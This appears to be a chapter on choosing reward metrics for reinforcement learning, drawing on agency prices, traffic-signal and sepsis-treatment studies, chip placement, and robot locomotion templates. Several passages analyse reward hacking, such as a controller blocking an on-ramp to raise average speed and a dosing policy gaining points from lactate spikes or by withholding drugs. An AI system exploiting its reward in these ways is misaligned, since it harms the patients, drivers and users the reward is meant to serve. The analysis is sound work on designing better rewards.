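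A system that runs several power stations and loses points only when average air pollution in a nearby town exceeds 9 micrograms per cubic meter would treat 5 and 8.9 as equally good. If the dirtier stations were cheaper to run, it would let pollution rise to the limit. A penalty for every microgram would avoid this, but the designer would need to know how much harm a microgram does.

Since January 2026, police officers in California have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a self-driving car appears to break a traffic law. Counting these notices is much simpler than converting every legal penalty into one unit. However, officers can report only what they see, so penalizing a policy for notices would not discourage it from breaking the law on roads without police.

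### The price of a death and the price of an hour

Agencies often have to compare outcomes in different units, and some publish the prices they use. The best-known is the value of a statistical life, which the US Department of Transportation defines as the extra cost people would bear for safety improvements that together prevent one expected death. If people will pay an average of $10 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value is $10 × 100,000 = $1 million. Economists estimate it from surveys and from choices such as taking a safer job or buying a better bicycle helmet.

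The US Department of Transportation raises its value of a statistical life as prices and incomes rise. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) gives values of $9.1 million for 2012, $11.6 million for 2020 and $14.2 million for 2025. The department also puts a price on time because, as its *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* notes, safety rules sometimes slow travel.

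Knox and colleagues cite the 2020 figure to support their proposal to express a driving reward in money. The reward for a trip would be the expected change in net profit for everyone the trip affects. Designers already use money as the reward in stock trading and tax collection, where money is the goal, but Knox and colleagues knew of nobody who had done so for self-driving cars.

Suppose a change to how a car drives saves 2 minutes on each of a million trips and adds 0.01 expected deaths in total, and that an hour of travel time is worth $20. These figures are invented. The change saves 33,333 hours, worth about $667,000. At $11.6 million per statistical life, the added risk costs $116,000, so the net benefit is about $551,000.

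That result doesn't depend much on the exact price of a life, because the price would have to reach about $67 million to reverse it. The choice of prices matters more when the risk is higher. The table repeats the calculation for 0.05 expected deaths, using the newer value of a life and then $21.80 an hour for time. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists that hourly figure as the federal rate for local personal travel.

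| Expected deaths | Value of a statistical life | Value of an hour | Time saved | Added risk | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $11.6 million | $20.00 | $667,000 | $116,000 | +$551,000 |
| 0.05 | $11.6 million | $20.00 | $667,000 | $580,000 | +$87,000 |
| 0.05 | $14.2 million | $20.00 | $667,000 | $710,000 | −$43,000 |
| 0.05 | $14.2 million | $21.80 | $727,000 | $710,000 | +$17,000 |

Updating only the value of a life turns the riskier change from a gain into a loss, and updating the value of time as well turns it back into a gain. A designer who mixes prices from different years can therefore get a different policy by accident. Agencies also disagree. Caltrans values a public transport passenger's time at $16.45 an hour in its model. If the travellers were bus passengers, the riskier change would be a loss at that rate with either value of a life.

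Although outsiders can see and dispute the prices, the total doesn't show who gains and who loses. In the original example, each trip saves about 67 cents' worth of time and adds a 1 in 100 million chance of a death, which costs about 12 cents. If the travellers bear that risk themselves, the trade is like the ones they make when they buy a car. If the risk falls on children who live beside the road, the total is the same, even though the children get nothing in return. The method measures what people would pay to reduce risks to themselves, so it doesn't show whether they may impose risks on others.

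Some of the prices also favour particular groups. The federal rate for intercity personal travel is $28.20 an hour. A traffic controller that used both this rate and the federal rate for local travel would treat a minute's delay as 29% worse for an intercity traveller than for someone on a local trip. Few people would expect that from a controller meant to smooth traffic, and they would have to look up the rates to find out.

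Deaths are also too rare for the policy to learn from them directly in training. At 0.01 deaths per million trips, a simulation of a million trips would contain no deaths about 99% of the time. The reward would include the time savings on every trip but almost never the $11.6 million penalty. The designer would have to estimate the risk from more frequent events, such as near misses and high speeds, and subtract the expected cost each time one occurs. The price of a life is then useful only to the extent that the estimate is accurate. In the example, the change would stop being worthwhile if the true risk were about six times the estimated one.

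### When an agency withdraws a price

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). It made the change in its analysis of a rule on combustion turbines, which burn fuel to generate electricity (EPA, *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review*, 2026). Two years earlier, the agency estimated that its stricter limit on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032 and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent.

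The EPA now argues that such estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". According to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), the agency plans to resume them once its models meet "rigorous" standards. Until then, it will keep reporting the emissions themselves.

The economists at Resources for the Future reply that the agency has published ranges alongside its best estimates for decades, and that independent scientific panels have repeatedly reviewed and supported its methods. They note that the new analysis has six lines on uncertainty about costs but states those costs in dollars. These economists do this kind of valuation, so they have a professional interest in defending it. But their point about costs is hard to answer, because if uncertainty makes it wrong to put a money value on benefits, it should also be wrong to put one on costs.

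A spokesperson told Axios that the agency still considers and values the health effects it no longer monetises. Officials can do so by reading a table of emissions next to a table of costs and giving weight to both, but a reinforcement-learning policy whose reward is a sum of money can't, because an outcome without a price adds nothing to the sum.

Suppose, for illustration, that running a turbine for an hour saves $1,000 compared with a cleaner source but does $3,000 of damage to health. Under the old method, a system that chose between them would lose $2,000 by using the turbine. If the designer followed the agency and stopped putting a price on health damage, the system would gain $1,000 and learn to use the turbine whenever it could, even though the turbine would be no cleaner than before.

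The EPA had reversed itself before. During the first Trump administration, it left the benefits of reducing fine particles out of a proposed revision to its rule on mercury from power stations. The agency returned to its earlier methods under President Biden and abandoned them again in 2026. Newsday reports that Republican and Democratic administrations have assigned different monetary values to a life since the agency began. A designer who uses the official value also adopts the current government's judgement, and may have to retrain the system after an election.

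### From road delay to miles travelled

Sometimes an agency replaces a metric because the government's aims have changed. For many years, California's environmental reviews judged the traffic effects of new buildings and roads by "level of service", which grades roads by delay. The Highway Capacity Manual, the standard American reference, gives a junction with traffic lights an A if delay averages at most 10 seconds per vehicle and an F if it averages more than 80.

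In California, a block of flats near a railway station could count as environmentally harmful because it added cars to a nearby junction. The usual remedy was to widen the road, which tends to encourage more driving. Senate Bill 743, passed in 2013, required the state to find another measure. Since July 2020, reviewers have generally looked at the vehicle miles a project adds, and delay to drivers no longer counts as environmental harm in itself.

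A traffic-light controller rewarded for a good level of service would try to reduce average delay per vehicle. Suppose 900 cars on a main road wait 5 seconds each, while 20 cars on a side street wait 200 seconds each. The average delay is (900 × 5 + 20 × 200) / 920 ≈ 9.2 seconds, which earns an A even though the drivers on the side street wait more than three minutes. A bus with fifty passengers would count as one vehicle, and pedestrians waiting to cross would not count.

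Vehicle miles travelled would be an even worse reward for this controller. A set of traffic lights can't reduce driving the way planners can, by putting homes near shops and stations. The simplest way for the controller to reduce the miles that cars travel through the junction would be to keep every light red.

The new measure, vehicle miles, is still useful for overseeing a traffic controller. The Project Flow controller on Route 24 is rewarded for speed, and faster traffic may attract people who would otherwise have taken the train or stayed at home. A reviewer who looked only at delay would consider the controller a success, but also tracking vehicle miles over several years could show whether it had increased driving, which Senate Bill 743 was meant to discourage.

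### Whether to follow the agency

Agencies can claim a public authority that a private design team lacks. The California DMV issued draft rules in August 2024, held a workshop and a hearing, and took several rounds of comments before adopting the final version 20 months later. Companies must now submit data in a standard format with fixed definitions and units, and crash reports must match the federal format. A team that invents its own metrics will rarely have data this consistent, and outsiders will find its results harder to compare.

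Existing rules can also make a task safer to automate. In Interconnects' *Constructing Axes for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the Berkeley white paper, suggests judging uses of reinforcement learning partly by how much regulation already covers the activity. He rates transport as fairly safe by this measure because cars already have many rules to follow. But he also worries that automated cars could fill quiet roads and make them unusable for pedestrians. This could happen even if every car obeyed the law, because traffic law governs the behaviour of individual vehicles and not the effect of thousands choosing the same street.

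Public consultation doesn't make an agency neutral either. Many of the DMV's revisions followed comments from manufacturers, who had more at stake than most residents and more staff to write comments. The process is also slow. Knox and colleagues described the weaknesses of disengagement reports years before California dropped them. A company can retrain a policy many times in the 20 months it takes to change a rule.

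Agency statistics usually work better as oversight metrics than as reward metrics. Regulators collect them to decide where to investigate, and an investigator can ask why a number has changed. Agency prices for time and risk are better suited to a reward because agencies designed them to weigh unlike outcomes against each other, but the reward designer still has to check whose time and whose risk they cover.

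Keeping the price separate from the outcome also helps. Some multi-objective reinforcement learning methods let a designer train a set of policies and decide afterwards how to weigh their outcomes. Knox and colleagues give the example of fuel, whose price changes too often for a fixed weight. The same approach would let a designer replace $11.6 million with $14.2 million without retraining. If an agency withdraws a price altogether, the designer can keep the last published value or take one from another agency. A designer who sets the price to zero instead should be able to justify that choice to the people who breathe the air.

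## Metrics taken from established practice in a field

When no agency has published a suitable measure, a designer can follow domain precedent, which means adopting a measure because practitioners rely on it or because earlier papers used it in their rewards. This saves work and makes results comparable, and people who have spent years on a problem often know which quantities matter.

The value of a precedent depends on why the field adopted the measure. There may be data or an argument connecting the measure to the outcome people want, or the field may use it out of custom or convenience, because it is easy to compute or because researchers need it to compare their results with last year's. A citation alone doesn't show which is the case, so the designer has to trace the citations back and check whether any source supports the measure with data or an argument.

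### Traffic signals

A traffic-light controller decides which roads get a green light and for how long. Drivers want short journeys, but a journey time is known only at the end and depends on many things the lights don't control. So researchers have rewarded controllers for short queues, little delay, high speed or low "pressure", which compares the queues on either side of a junction.

Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, compared many of these rewards on a simulated copy of a real junction in Greater Manchester. They trained a neural-network version of Q-learning ten times on each reward and kept the best policy for each. They ran these policies in 100 simulations at each of three levels of traffic and measured how long the average vehicle stood still.

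The rewards differ in what they penalize. The queue reward subtracts the number of queuing vehicles. The lost-time reward subtracts the time vehicles lose by driving below the maximum speed, so a car that drives at a third of that speed for 6 seconds loses 4 seconds. A stopped-time reward subtracts nothing for the same car, because it is moving. The "change" rewards compare the latest delay with the delay before the previous decision. The speed reward is the average speed of the approaching vehicles as a share of the maximum.

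| Reward or method | Average wait, light traffic (s) | Medium (s) | Heavy (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, scaled by demand | 6.1 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Average speed | 6.2 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Queue length | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Lost time | 6.8 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Stopped time | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Change in lost time | 8.3 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| Change in stopped time | 7.2 | 16.6 | 29.2 |
| Vehicles getting through | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
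| Conventional sensor-based control, no learning | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |

Seven earlier projects had used a change in delay as their reward, but both versions of this reward were among the worst in this test. In medium and heavy traffic, the policy trained on the change in stopped time did worse than the conventional controller. Choosing the reward because earlier projects had used it would therefore have been a mistake.

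Stopped time also did poorly, even though the researchers judged every policy by it. They suggest that it doesn't penalise vehicles creeping forward in a jam, and that it depends on earlier events, which makes learning harder. They don't explain the very poor result for the number of vehicles getting through. One possible reason is that this reward counts vehicles between decisions. Extending a green light takes 0.6 seconds, while changing the lights takes much longer and lets more vehicles through before the next decision, so the policy may have learned to keep changing them.

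The study is better evidence for avoiding the bad rewards than for choosing among the good ones. In heavy traffic, waits under both the speed and queue rewards varied by several seconds between simulations, more than the difference between the two rewards' average waits. The study also picked the best of ten policies, which hides how often training on a given reward fails, and its simulation had no pedestrians.

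A speed metric that works on one road can fail on another. In the MIT lecture *Incorporating domain knowledge into reinforcement learning*, Wu (2026) gives the example of a policy that learned to raise average traffic speed by blocking an on-ramp. At the Manchester junction, the average included vehicles on every approach, so the policy couldn't improve it by keeping some of them out. The reward for the Route 24 freeway controller is also mostly speed, and it doesn't have this protection if it counts only cars that are already on the freeway.

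### When the goal is lower emissions

A precedent for reducing delay may not carry over to another goal. Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023), in *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, wanted to reduce carbon dioxide emissions at a simulated crossroads. They trained one policy on the obvious reward, the negative of the emissions, but it stopped improving after the first simulated hour and ended up with higher emissions than a policy trained on speed.

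The researchers also measured the rank correlation between each reward and emissions over the course of training, where −1 means that emissions always fell when the reward rose. The correlation was −0.83 for the speed reward and −0.36 for the queue length reward. For a reward for less braking, it was +0.51, so emissions tended to be higher when the policy earned more reward. This may be because a car standing at a red light isn't braking but still burns fuel.

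Braking was useful in combination with queues, however. A reward that weighted the two equally scored −0.89 and led to the lowest emissions of all. Adding queues to speed, the best single metric, made the results worse, and the mixture worked well only when the weight on queues was close to zero. Schumacher and colleagues could not predict from the single metrics which combinations would succeed. A paper showing that a metric works alone is therefore weak evidence for adding it to a reward that already has other terms.

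The emissions reward had a correlation of −1 with emissions, by definition, and still failed. A reward can describe the goal exactly and still be too hard for a particular algorithm to learn from. The study used one algorithm on one artificial crossroads. As in the Hungry Thirsty experiment, another algorithm might have reversed the result.

### The argument for pressure

Pressure has a mathematical justification. The pressure for traffic going from one road to another is the number of vehicles waiting upstream minus the number waiting downstream. In 2013, the control theorist Pravin Varaiya analysed a rule called max pressure, which gives the green light to the set of movements with the greatest total pressure, adjusted for how fast each can flow.

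The argument uses the sum of the squares of all the queues, which becomes large if any queue gets long. Suppose a vehicle moves from a queue of a vehicles to a queue of b vehicles. The sum changes by

(a − 1)² + (b + 1)² − a² − b² = 2 − 2(a − b)

If 10 vehicles are waiting upstream and 4 downstream, letting one through lowers the sum of the squared queue lengths from 116 to 106. If 10 are waiting on both sides, it raises the sum by 2. Giving the green light to the movement with the greatest pressure therefore brings the sum down fastest. Varaiya used this to prove that the rule, which needs no traffic forecast, keeps queues from growing without limit whenever any signal plan could do so. The proof assumes that every road has room for a queue of any length.

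The proof guarantees that a fixed rule keeps queues bounded. It doesn't guarantee short waits, and it doesn't cover a policy rewarded for keeping pressure low. Such a policy could do well by letting the next road fill up, because twenty vehicles upstream and twenty downstream give a pressure of zero, the same as two empty roads.

Experimental results for pressure are mixed. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues note that it has worked well in large networks, but they couldn't test it because their sensors didn't cover the roads downstream. Wu reports relative delay, where lower is better, for 164 variants of a signal-control task in Salt Lake City. Fixed timings scored 0.82 and the max-pressure rule 0.98. MPLight, a learned controller with a pressure reward, scored 1.11, and the other learned controllers ranged from 1.06 to 1.69. These controllers differ in more than their rewards, so the figures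 don't isolate the effect of pressure, but they do show that a sound argument for a rule doesn't guarantee good results from a policy trained on the same quantity.

### Sepsis treatment

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and keep adjusting the doses. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the "AI Clinician", a dosing policy learned from the records of past intensive-care patients. Its reward was positive if the patient was alive after 90 days and negative if not. The researchers reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations.

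Critics, including Omer Gottesman and colleagues, argued that such comparisons are unreliable. Doctors treat sicker patients differently, partly because of what they see at the bedside but don't record. Few patients receive exactly the sequence of doses that a new policy would have chosen, so an estimate of its performance can depend on a handful of patients.

Those objections concern the evaluation. Survival is also hard to learn from, though few people would dispute that it belongs in the reward. Recent studies follow patients for 72 hours in four-hour steps, which gives 18 decisions per patient, each with 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. One result at the end doesn't show which decisions helped, and much can happen to a patient between the third day and the ninetieth.

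Researchers have therefore added early measures. The most common is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, so the worst possible total is 24. Another is lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) gives two reasons for preferring SOFA to survival: it is available immediately and it has more levels. These advantages make learning easier, but they don't show that a policy that lowers SOFA saves lives.

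*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) follows the design of an earlier sepsis paper for its early rewards. At each step the policy receives

r = −0.025 × [1 if SOFA is above 0 and unchanged] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. At the end of an episode, the policy gains 15 points if the patient survives and loses 15 if the patient dies. It also loses 10 points for breaking treatment guidelines. *medDreamer* (2025) uses the same three early terms, but clinicians set the weights.

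The lactate term is surprisingly large relative to the SOFA term. If lactate is in the usual unit, a rise of 1 mmol/L lowers the reward by 2 × tanh(1) ≈ 1.52 points, about as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA, which is half of the whole scale. A rise of 0.06 mmol/L lowers it about as much as one SOFA point. A doctor would probably question those weights, but a reader who saw only the list of metrics would think this was mainly a SOFA reward.

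The tanh is meant to keep the early rewards from outweighing survival, but it also lets a policy gain points when lactate spikes and then falls slowly. Suppose a patient's lactate jumps by 4 in one step and then falls by 1 in each of the next four. The jump subtracts 2 × tanh(4) ≈ 2.0 points, and the four falls add 4 × 1.52 ≈ 6.1. Lactate ends where it started, but the policy has gained about 4.1 points more than it would have by keeping lactate steady. The simulated bicycle that earned points by going forward and back had the same kind of reward. A dosing policy may or may not be able to cause such a spike, but the reward is higher for that course of illness than for a stable one.

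SOFA has its own weakness as a target, because treatment can change the score directly. In the original scoring table, a patient with low blood pressure gets 1 point without vasopressors and 3 points on a small dose of noradrenaline. The higher score makes sense in past records, since doctors give the drug to sicker patients. But a policy that controls the drug could improve the score by withholding it.

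*TECM* (2025) criticizes SOFA as too coarse, since platelet counts of 102 and 149 both score 1 point while 99 scores 2, and replaces its steps with smooth curves. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) keeps a smoothed SOFA in the reward but removes lactate from it and sets a safety limit on lactate of 8.5 mmol/L instead. It cites a clinical study in which patients with higher lactate were more likely to die, which supports using lactate as a warning sign but doesn't show that lowering it by any available means prevents deaths. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a SOFA reward into a shared test environment, so later papers may use SOFA simply because the benchmark does.

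*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards using records of 25,370 intensive-care stays in Boston. One rewarded only survival, one added SOFA and lactate, and one added an early-warning score based on vital signs. The researchers derived a fourth from discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. A language model scored each summary from 1 (death after a rapid, possibly avoidable decline) to 5 (good recovery). On a sample of 150, its scores agreed with those of three clinicians about as well as the clinicians' scores agreed with one another. The researchers then trained a reward model to give higher total rewards to patients with higher scores.

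Adding SOFA and lactate to a reward based on survival alone made it a worse guide to recovery. The correlation between a patient's total reward and the number of days in the first week that the patient was alive and without organ support fell from 0.38 to 0.30. The reward learned from summaries had a correlation of 0.48. It correlated slightly less strongly with deaths in hospital than the SOFA and lactate reward did (−0.57 compared with −0.63).

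Tan and colleagues then trained a policy on each reward with the same algorithm and examined how patients fared when their doctors' doses were close to the policy's. The learned reward and the survival reward gave similar results for deaths. Agreement with the learned-reward policy was associated with better recovery, and this pattern held among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. Agreement with a policy that picked doses at random had a weak or inconsistent relationship with outcomes, which partly answers the older criticism that almost any policy can look good in such a comparison.

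These are associations in past records, so they don't settle the matter, as the researchers acknowledge. Their finding on the amount of treatment is also partly circular. If a policy recommends low doses, high doses will be far from its recommendations whether or not the patients needed them.

### Chip layout

A computer chip contains large blocks, called macros, and many thousands of small standard cells. Designers place the macros first, and software then places the cells and routes the wires between them. Power consumption and speed become clear only after routing. In *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Google researchers trained a policy to place macros. They described the output of a commercial design tool as their "true reward" but trained on a quicker substitute. *On Joint Learning for Solving Placement and Routing in Chip Design* (2021) explains that the tools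 take several hours to evaluate a layout, while training needs thousands of layouts.

The main substitute is an estimate of wire length. For each set of connected points, software draws the smallest rectangle around them and adds its width and height. Points at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (1, 4) fit in a rectangle 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. Designers usually combine this with density, which measures how tightly parts are packed, and congestion, which estimates where there will be too many wires for the available space. Google's 2020 paper justified wire length on the grounds that it takes little computation and correlates with power and speed.

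Later papers often needed less justification for their metrics. *MaskPlace* (2022) calls the wire-length estimate "widely used" and its congestion estimate "a common way to evaluate". *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (2024) drops that congestion estimate as inaccurate and checks final layouts with a commercial tool. *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that several of Google's shortcuts, such as grouping the standard cells, save much time without significantly harming the feedback. This supports the way Google calculated its substitute but doesn't show whether the substitute predicts the finished chip.

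In 2021, Google claimed in *Nature* that its method matched or beat human designers, which started a long dispute. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested the method, now called AlphaChip, and argued that its reward predicts final quality poorly. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, called this study of the reward flawed. They also objected that the critics had skipped pre-training on other chips, used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, stopped training too early and used outdated chip technology. They conceded that the density and congestion terms might need adjusting for older technology.

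Cheng and colleagues have since revised their study to meet these objections. They used Google's pre-trained model, about ten times as many processes as before, twice the recommended amount of training, and designs in two 7-nanometre technologies. The table shows one of their results, for the four-core BlackParrot processor in an older, 45-nanometre technology. The substitute reward is the negative of the proxy cost, which is the wire-length term plus half the density and half the congestion. Lateness is the total time by which signals miss their deadlines.

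| | AlphaChip, pre-trained | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Wire-length term | 0.066 | 0.054 |
| Density term | 0.755 | 1.158 |
| Congestion term | 1.053 | 1.260 |
| Proxy cost (lower is better) | 0.970 | 1.263 |
| Final power (mW) | 4,569 | 4,470 |
| Final lateness (ns) | 1,487 | 322 |

The human's layout has a 30% higher proxy cost but uses less power and has less than a quarter of the lateness. Wire length correctly ranked the human's layout as better, but density and congestion ranked it as worse. Wire length had little influence because it makes up only 0.054 of the human layout's proxy cost of 1.263, about 4%. This single example in older technology could be an exception, and Google's concession about density and congestion applies to it. But human experts also did better on the final metrics in five of six comparisons on the larger designs, including both in 7-nanometre technology.

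To test the reward more directly, Cheng and colleagues took 30 AlphaChip layouts of one 7-nanometre design, all with a low proxy cost, and compared their ranking by proxy cost with their rankings by measures of final quality. The rank correlation was 0.40 with the length of the finished wires, 0.32 with power, and between 0.05 and 0.09 with two measures of timing. All 30 layouts were fairly good, and the correlations would probably be higher if the sample included terrible ones. But a policy late in training has to choose among fairly good layouts, so the reward needs to distinguish between them.

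Google's strongest evidence is that it uses AlphaChip layouts in its own AI processors. Goldie and colleagues count 10 in one generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that. *Nature* investigated the original paper and upheld it in 2024. Both sides have interests in the dispute, since the defenders built the system and one of its most prominent critics, Igor Markov, worked for a company that sells competing software.

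The deployments and the poor correlations are compatible. A weak reward can still produce some excellent layouts, and Google's engineers could check final timing before they accepted one. Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to win the chip team's trust. The deployments are therefore evidence for the whole process, including the checks, more than for the reward alone.

Studies of other systems have found the same weakness. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested six AI methods through the full design process on 20 circuits and found that placements with good intermediate scores often produced disappointing chips. *PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026) reports that all six produced worse results than a standard open-source program that also uses the design's logical structure.

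Chen and Han also measured at which stage of the process a useful signal appears. They made 20 layouts for each of ten circuits, ran all 200 through the full process, and ranked the layouts after each stage.

| Measure | Average rank correlation with final worst-case timing | Time per layout |
|---|---|---|
| Wire-length estimate | −0.03 | Under 1 minute |
| Timing estimate before clock wiring | 0.05 | 5 minutes |
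| Timing after clock wiring | 0.38 | 8 minutes |
| Timing after global routing, a rough plan of the wires | 0.86 | 12 minutes |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 (the reference) | 3.7 hours |

All the layouts came from one program with different settings, so the figures might differ for layouts from a learned policy. Still, the correlation after global routing was at least 0.78 on every circuit, while the correlation for wire length was negative on half of them. The original claim that wire length tracks power has some support, but the claim that it tracks speed now looks weak. Wire length is still used because estimating it takes far less computing time than evaluating the layouts, which would take about 2,000 machine-hours for 10,000 layouts at 12 minutes each. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) instead proposes learning the reward from experts' layouts,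 because quality depends on many factors besides wire length.

### What would justify a precedent

Correlations between a measure and an outcome in past data come from patients, junctions and layouts that nobody had optimised for the measure, so they cannot show that the correlation will survive optimisation (Goodhart's law). To justify using an established metric as a reward, a designer needs evidence that the outcome keeps improving as a policy gets better at the metric. Getting that evidence means training policies on the metric, measuring the outcome separately at several points, and comparing the results with those from other rewards.

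The traffic studies did much of this, and it is easy to do in a simulator. In an example from chip design, Chen and Han trained a model to predict timing after global routing, then moved the parts of each layout to improve the predicted timing. On five circuits left out of training, worst-case lateness improved by 22% and total lateness by 51% compared with the standard program. The model's rank correlation was only 0.31, so a modest correlation can be good enough if it persists under optimisation.

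Nobody can run the same experiment freely on patients. A trial would need doctors to approve each dose, and it would have to track survival as well as SOFA. Until such a trial is done, a designer can keep survival as the reward and add SOFA and lactate only as potential-based shaping, with the potential set to zero at the end of the run. The best policies would then be the same as under survival alone, and a spike in lactate followed by a slow recovery would no longer earn extra reward.

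## Metrics taken from public code repositories

Public repositories are an attractive source of metrics because they contain the reward code itself rather than a description of it, as a paper does. Anyone can read every term and weight, repeat the training, and compare versions. But code seldom records why its author chose a term, and someone can copy the term and run it without knowing the reason.

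### A template for walking robots

One widely reused template is legged_gym, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Nvidia released in 2021. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) simulated thousands of four-legged ANYmal robots at once and trained a policy in under four minutes to walk on flat ground. In each run, the software gives the robot a target velocity and turning rate. The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms.

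| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Matching the commanded velocity (0 to 1) | 1 |
| Matching the commanded turning rate (0 to 1) | 0.5 |
| Vertical velocity, squared | −4 |
| Roll and pitch rates, squared | −0.05 |
| Joint velocities and accelerations, squared | −0.001 |
| Joint torques, squared | −0.00002 |
| Rate of change of the target joint positions, squared | −0.25 |
| Number of collisions, such as a knee touching the ground | −0.001 |
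| Time each foot spends in the air, minus 0.5 s | 2 |

The software multiplies each weight by the time step, 0.02 s, so a robot that follows its commands perfectly earns 0.03 points per step, or 1.5 points per second. The first two terms shrink as the error grows, following exp(−error²/0.25). If the robot is 0.5 m/s off the commanded velocity, the first term falls from 1 to about 0.37.

Rudin and his co-authors briefly justify the terms. The first four make the robot go where it should and not move in other directions. The penalties on joints and collisions are meant to make its motion smoother and more natural, and the air-time term encourages longer steps because they look better. The researchers also tuned the weights by trial and error, which fixed some early policies that dragged a leg or held the body too high or too low.

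These choices are reasonable for a research team that wants a robot to walk well on a real staircase, but someone who buys a robot to inspect sewers may not care how its steps look.

### What later projects kept

The table compares six of the paper's weights with three later sets. The first is an example in Context7's *legged gym*, a third-party guide to the code. The second is from MotrixLab's *Unitree GO1 Locomotion*, which documents a reward for a different four-legged robot. The third is from *HORIZON* (2026), a research paper.

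| Term | 2021 paper | Guide's example | Go1 robot | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded velocity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Commanded turning rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Vertical velocity | −4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Roll and pitch rates | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Joint torques | −0.00002 | −0.00001 | −0.00001 | −0.0002 (normalised torques) |
| Air time | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Similar numbers don't prove that anyone copied them. But the Go1 reward also includes a posture penalty with a weight of −0.0, which has no effect and is probably left over from a template.

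The weight on roll and pitch is the same in all four columns, and *Parameter Tuning Guide*, written for a robot with arms, uses it too. The weight may have lasted because it affects the reward so little that few designers would notice if it were wrong. A body that rocks at 0.5 radians per second loses 0.05 × 0.25 ≈ 0.01 points per second, out of a possible 1.5.

Some projects explain their reward terms. Menlo's *Reinforcement learning reward design* rewards air time to stop its robot from shuffling, and notes that the robot's legs are light enough for a dynamic walk. It also penalises foot forces above about 350 newtons to protect the hardware. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) gives the same reason for its air-time term, but its threshold is a foot height of 0.5 m, not a time of 0.5 s. Other projects only cite earlier work. *Learning Velocity-based Humanoid Locomotion* (2024) states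 that an earlier paper "largely inspired" its reward functions and weights.

In newer code, a project can inherit reward terms without copying any text. Isaac Lab, Nvidia's framework for training robots, has a general reward that designers can modify for each robot. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* quotes the version for the H1, a humanoid. This version switches off the penalty on vertical velocity, adds a penalty of 200 for failures that end the run, and replaces the air-time term with one for two legs. Any general term that the H1 code doesn't mention stays in the reward, so a person who reads only that file sees only part of the reward.

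### What else a copied weight depends on

A weight that works for one robot may be wrong for another. Suppose a robot's twelve joints each exert a torque of 40 N·m. The squared torques add up to 19,200, and at the paper's weight the penalty is 0.38 points per second, a quarter of what the robot can earn by following its commands. A lighter robot that needs only 10 N·m per joint would lose 0.02 points per second, so the same weight would barely discourage unnecessary torque.

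The template transferred well to similar robots. Rudin and colleagues trained an older ANYmal, and a new one carrying an arm, without changing the reward. For the A1, which weighs a quarter as much, they lowered the torque penalty. This is surprising because a lighter robot already loses less reward to this penalty, and the paper doesn't explain the change. The two-legged Cassie did not walk properly until they added a reward for standing on one foot.

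The air-time threshold also depends on the robot. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, from a related codebase, uses 0.3 s instead of 0.5 s. In its version, a foot scores only when it lands, so a step lasting 0.4 s gains points with the 0.3 s threshold but loses points with the 0.5 s threshold. A foot that never leaves the ground scores zero. With the 0.5 s threshold, a small robot that naturally takes quick steps would therefore score higher on this term by dragging its feet, which the term is meant to discourage.

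This could explain a complaint in an online discussion, *How to tune feet_air_time weight for reward*. A user's small four-legged robot learned to walk but didn't lift its feet, even with an air-time reward. The discussion also includes a report that reward values from papers using legged_gym don't transfer to Isaac Lab. These are anecdotes, and there may be other causes.

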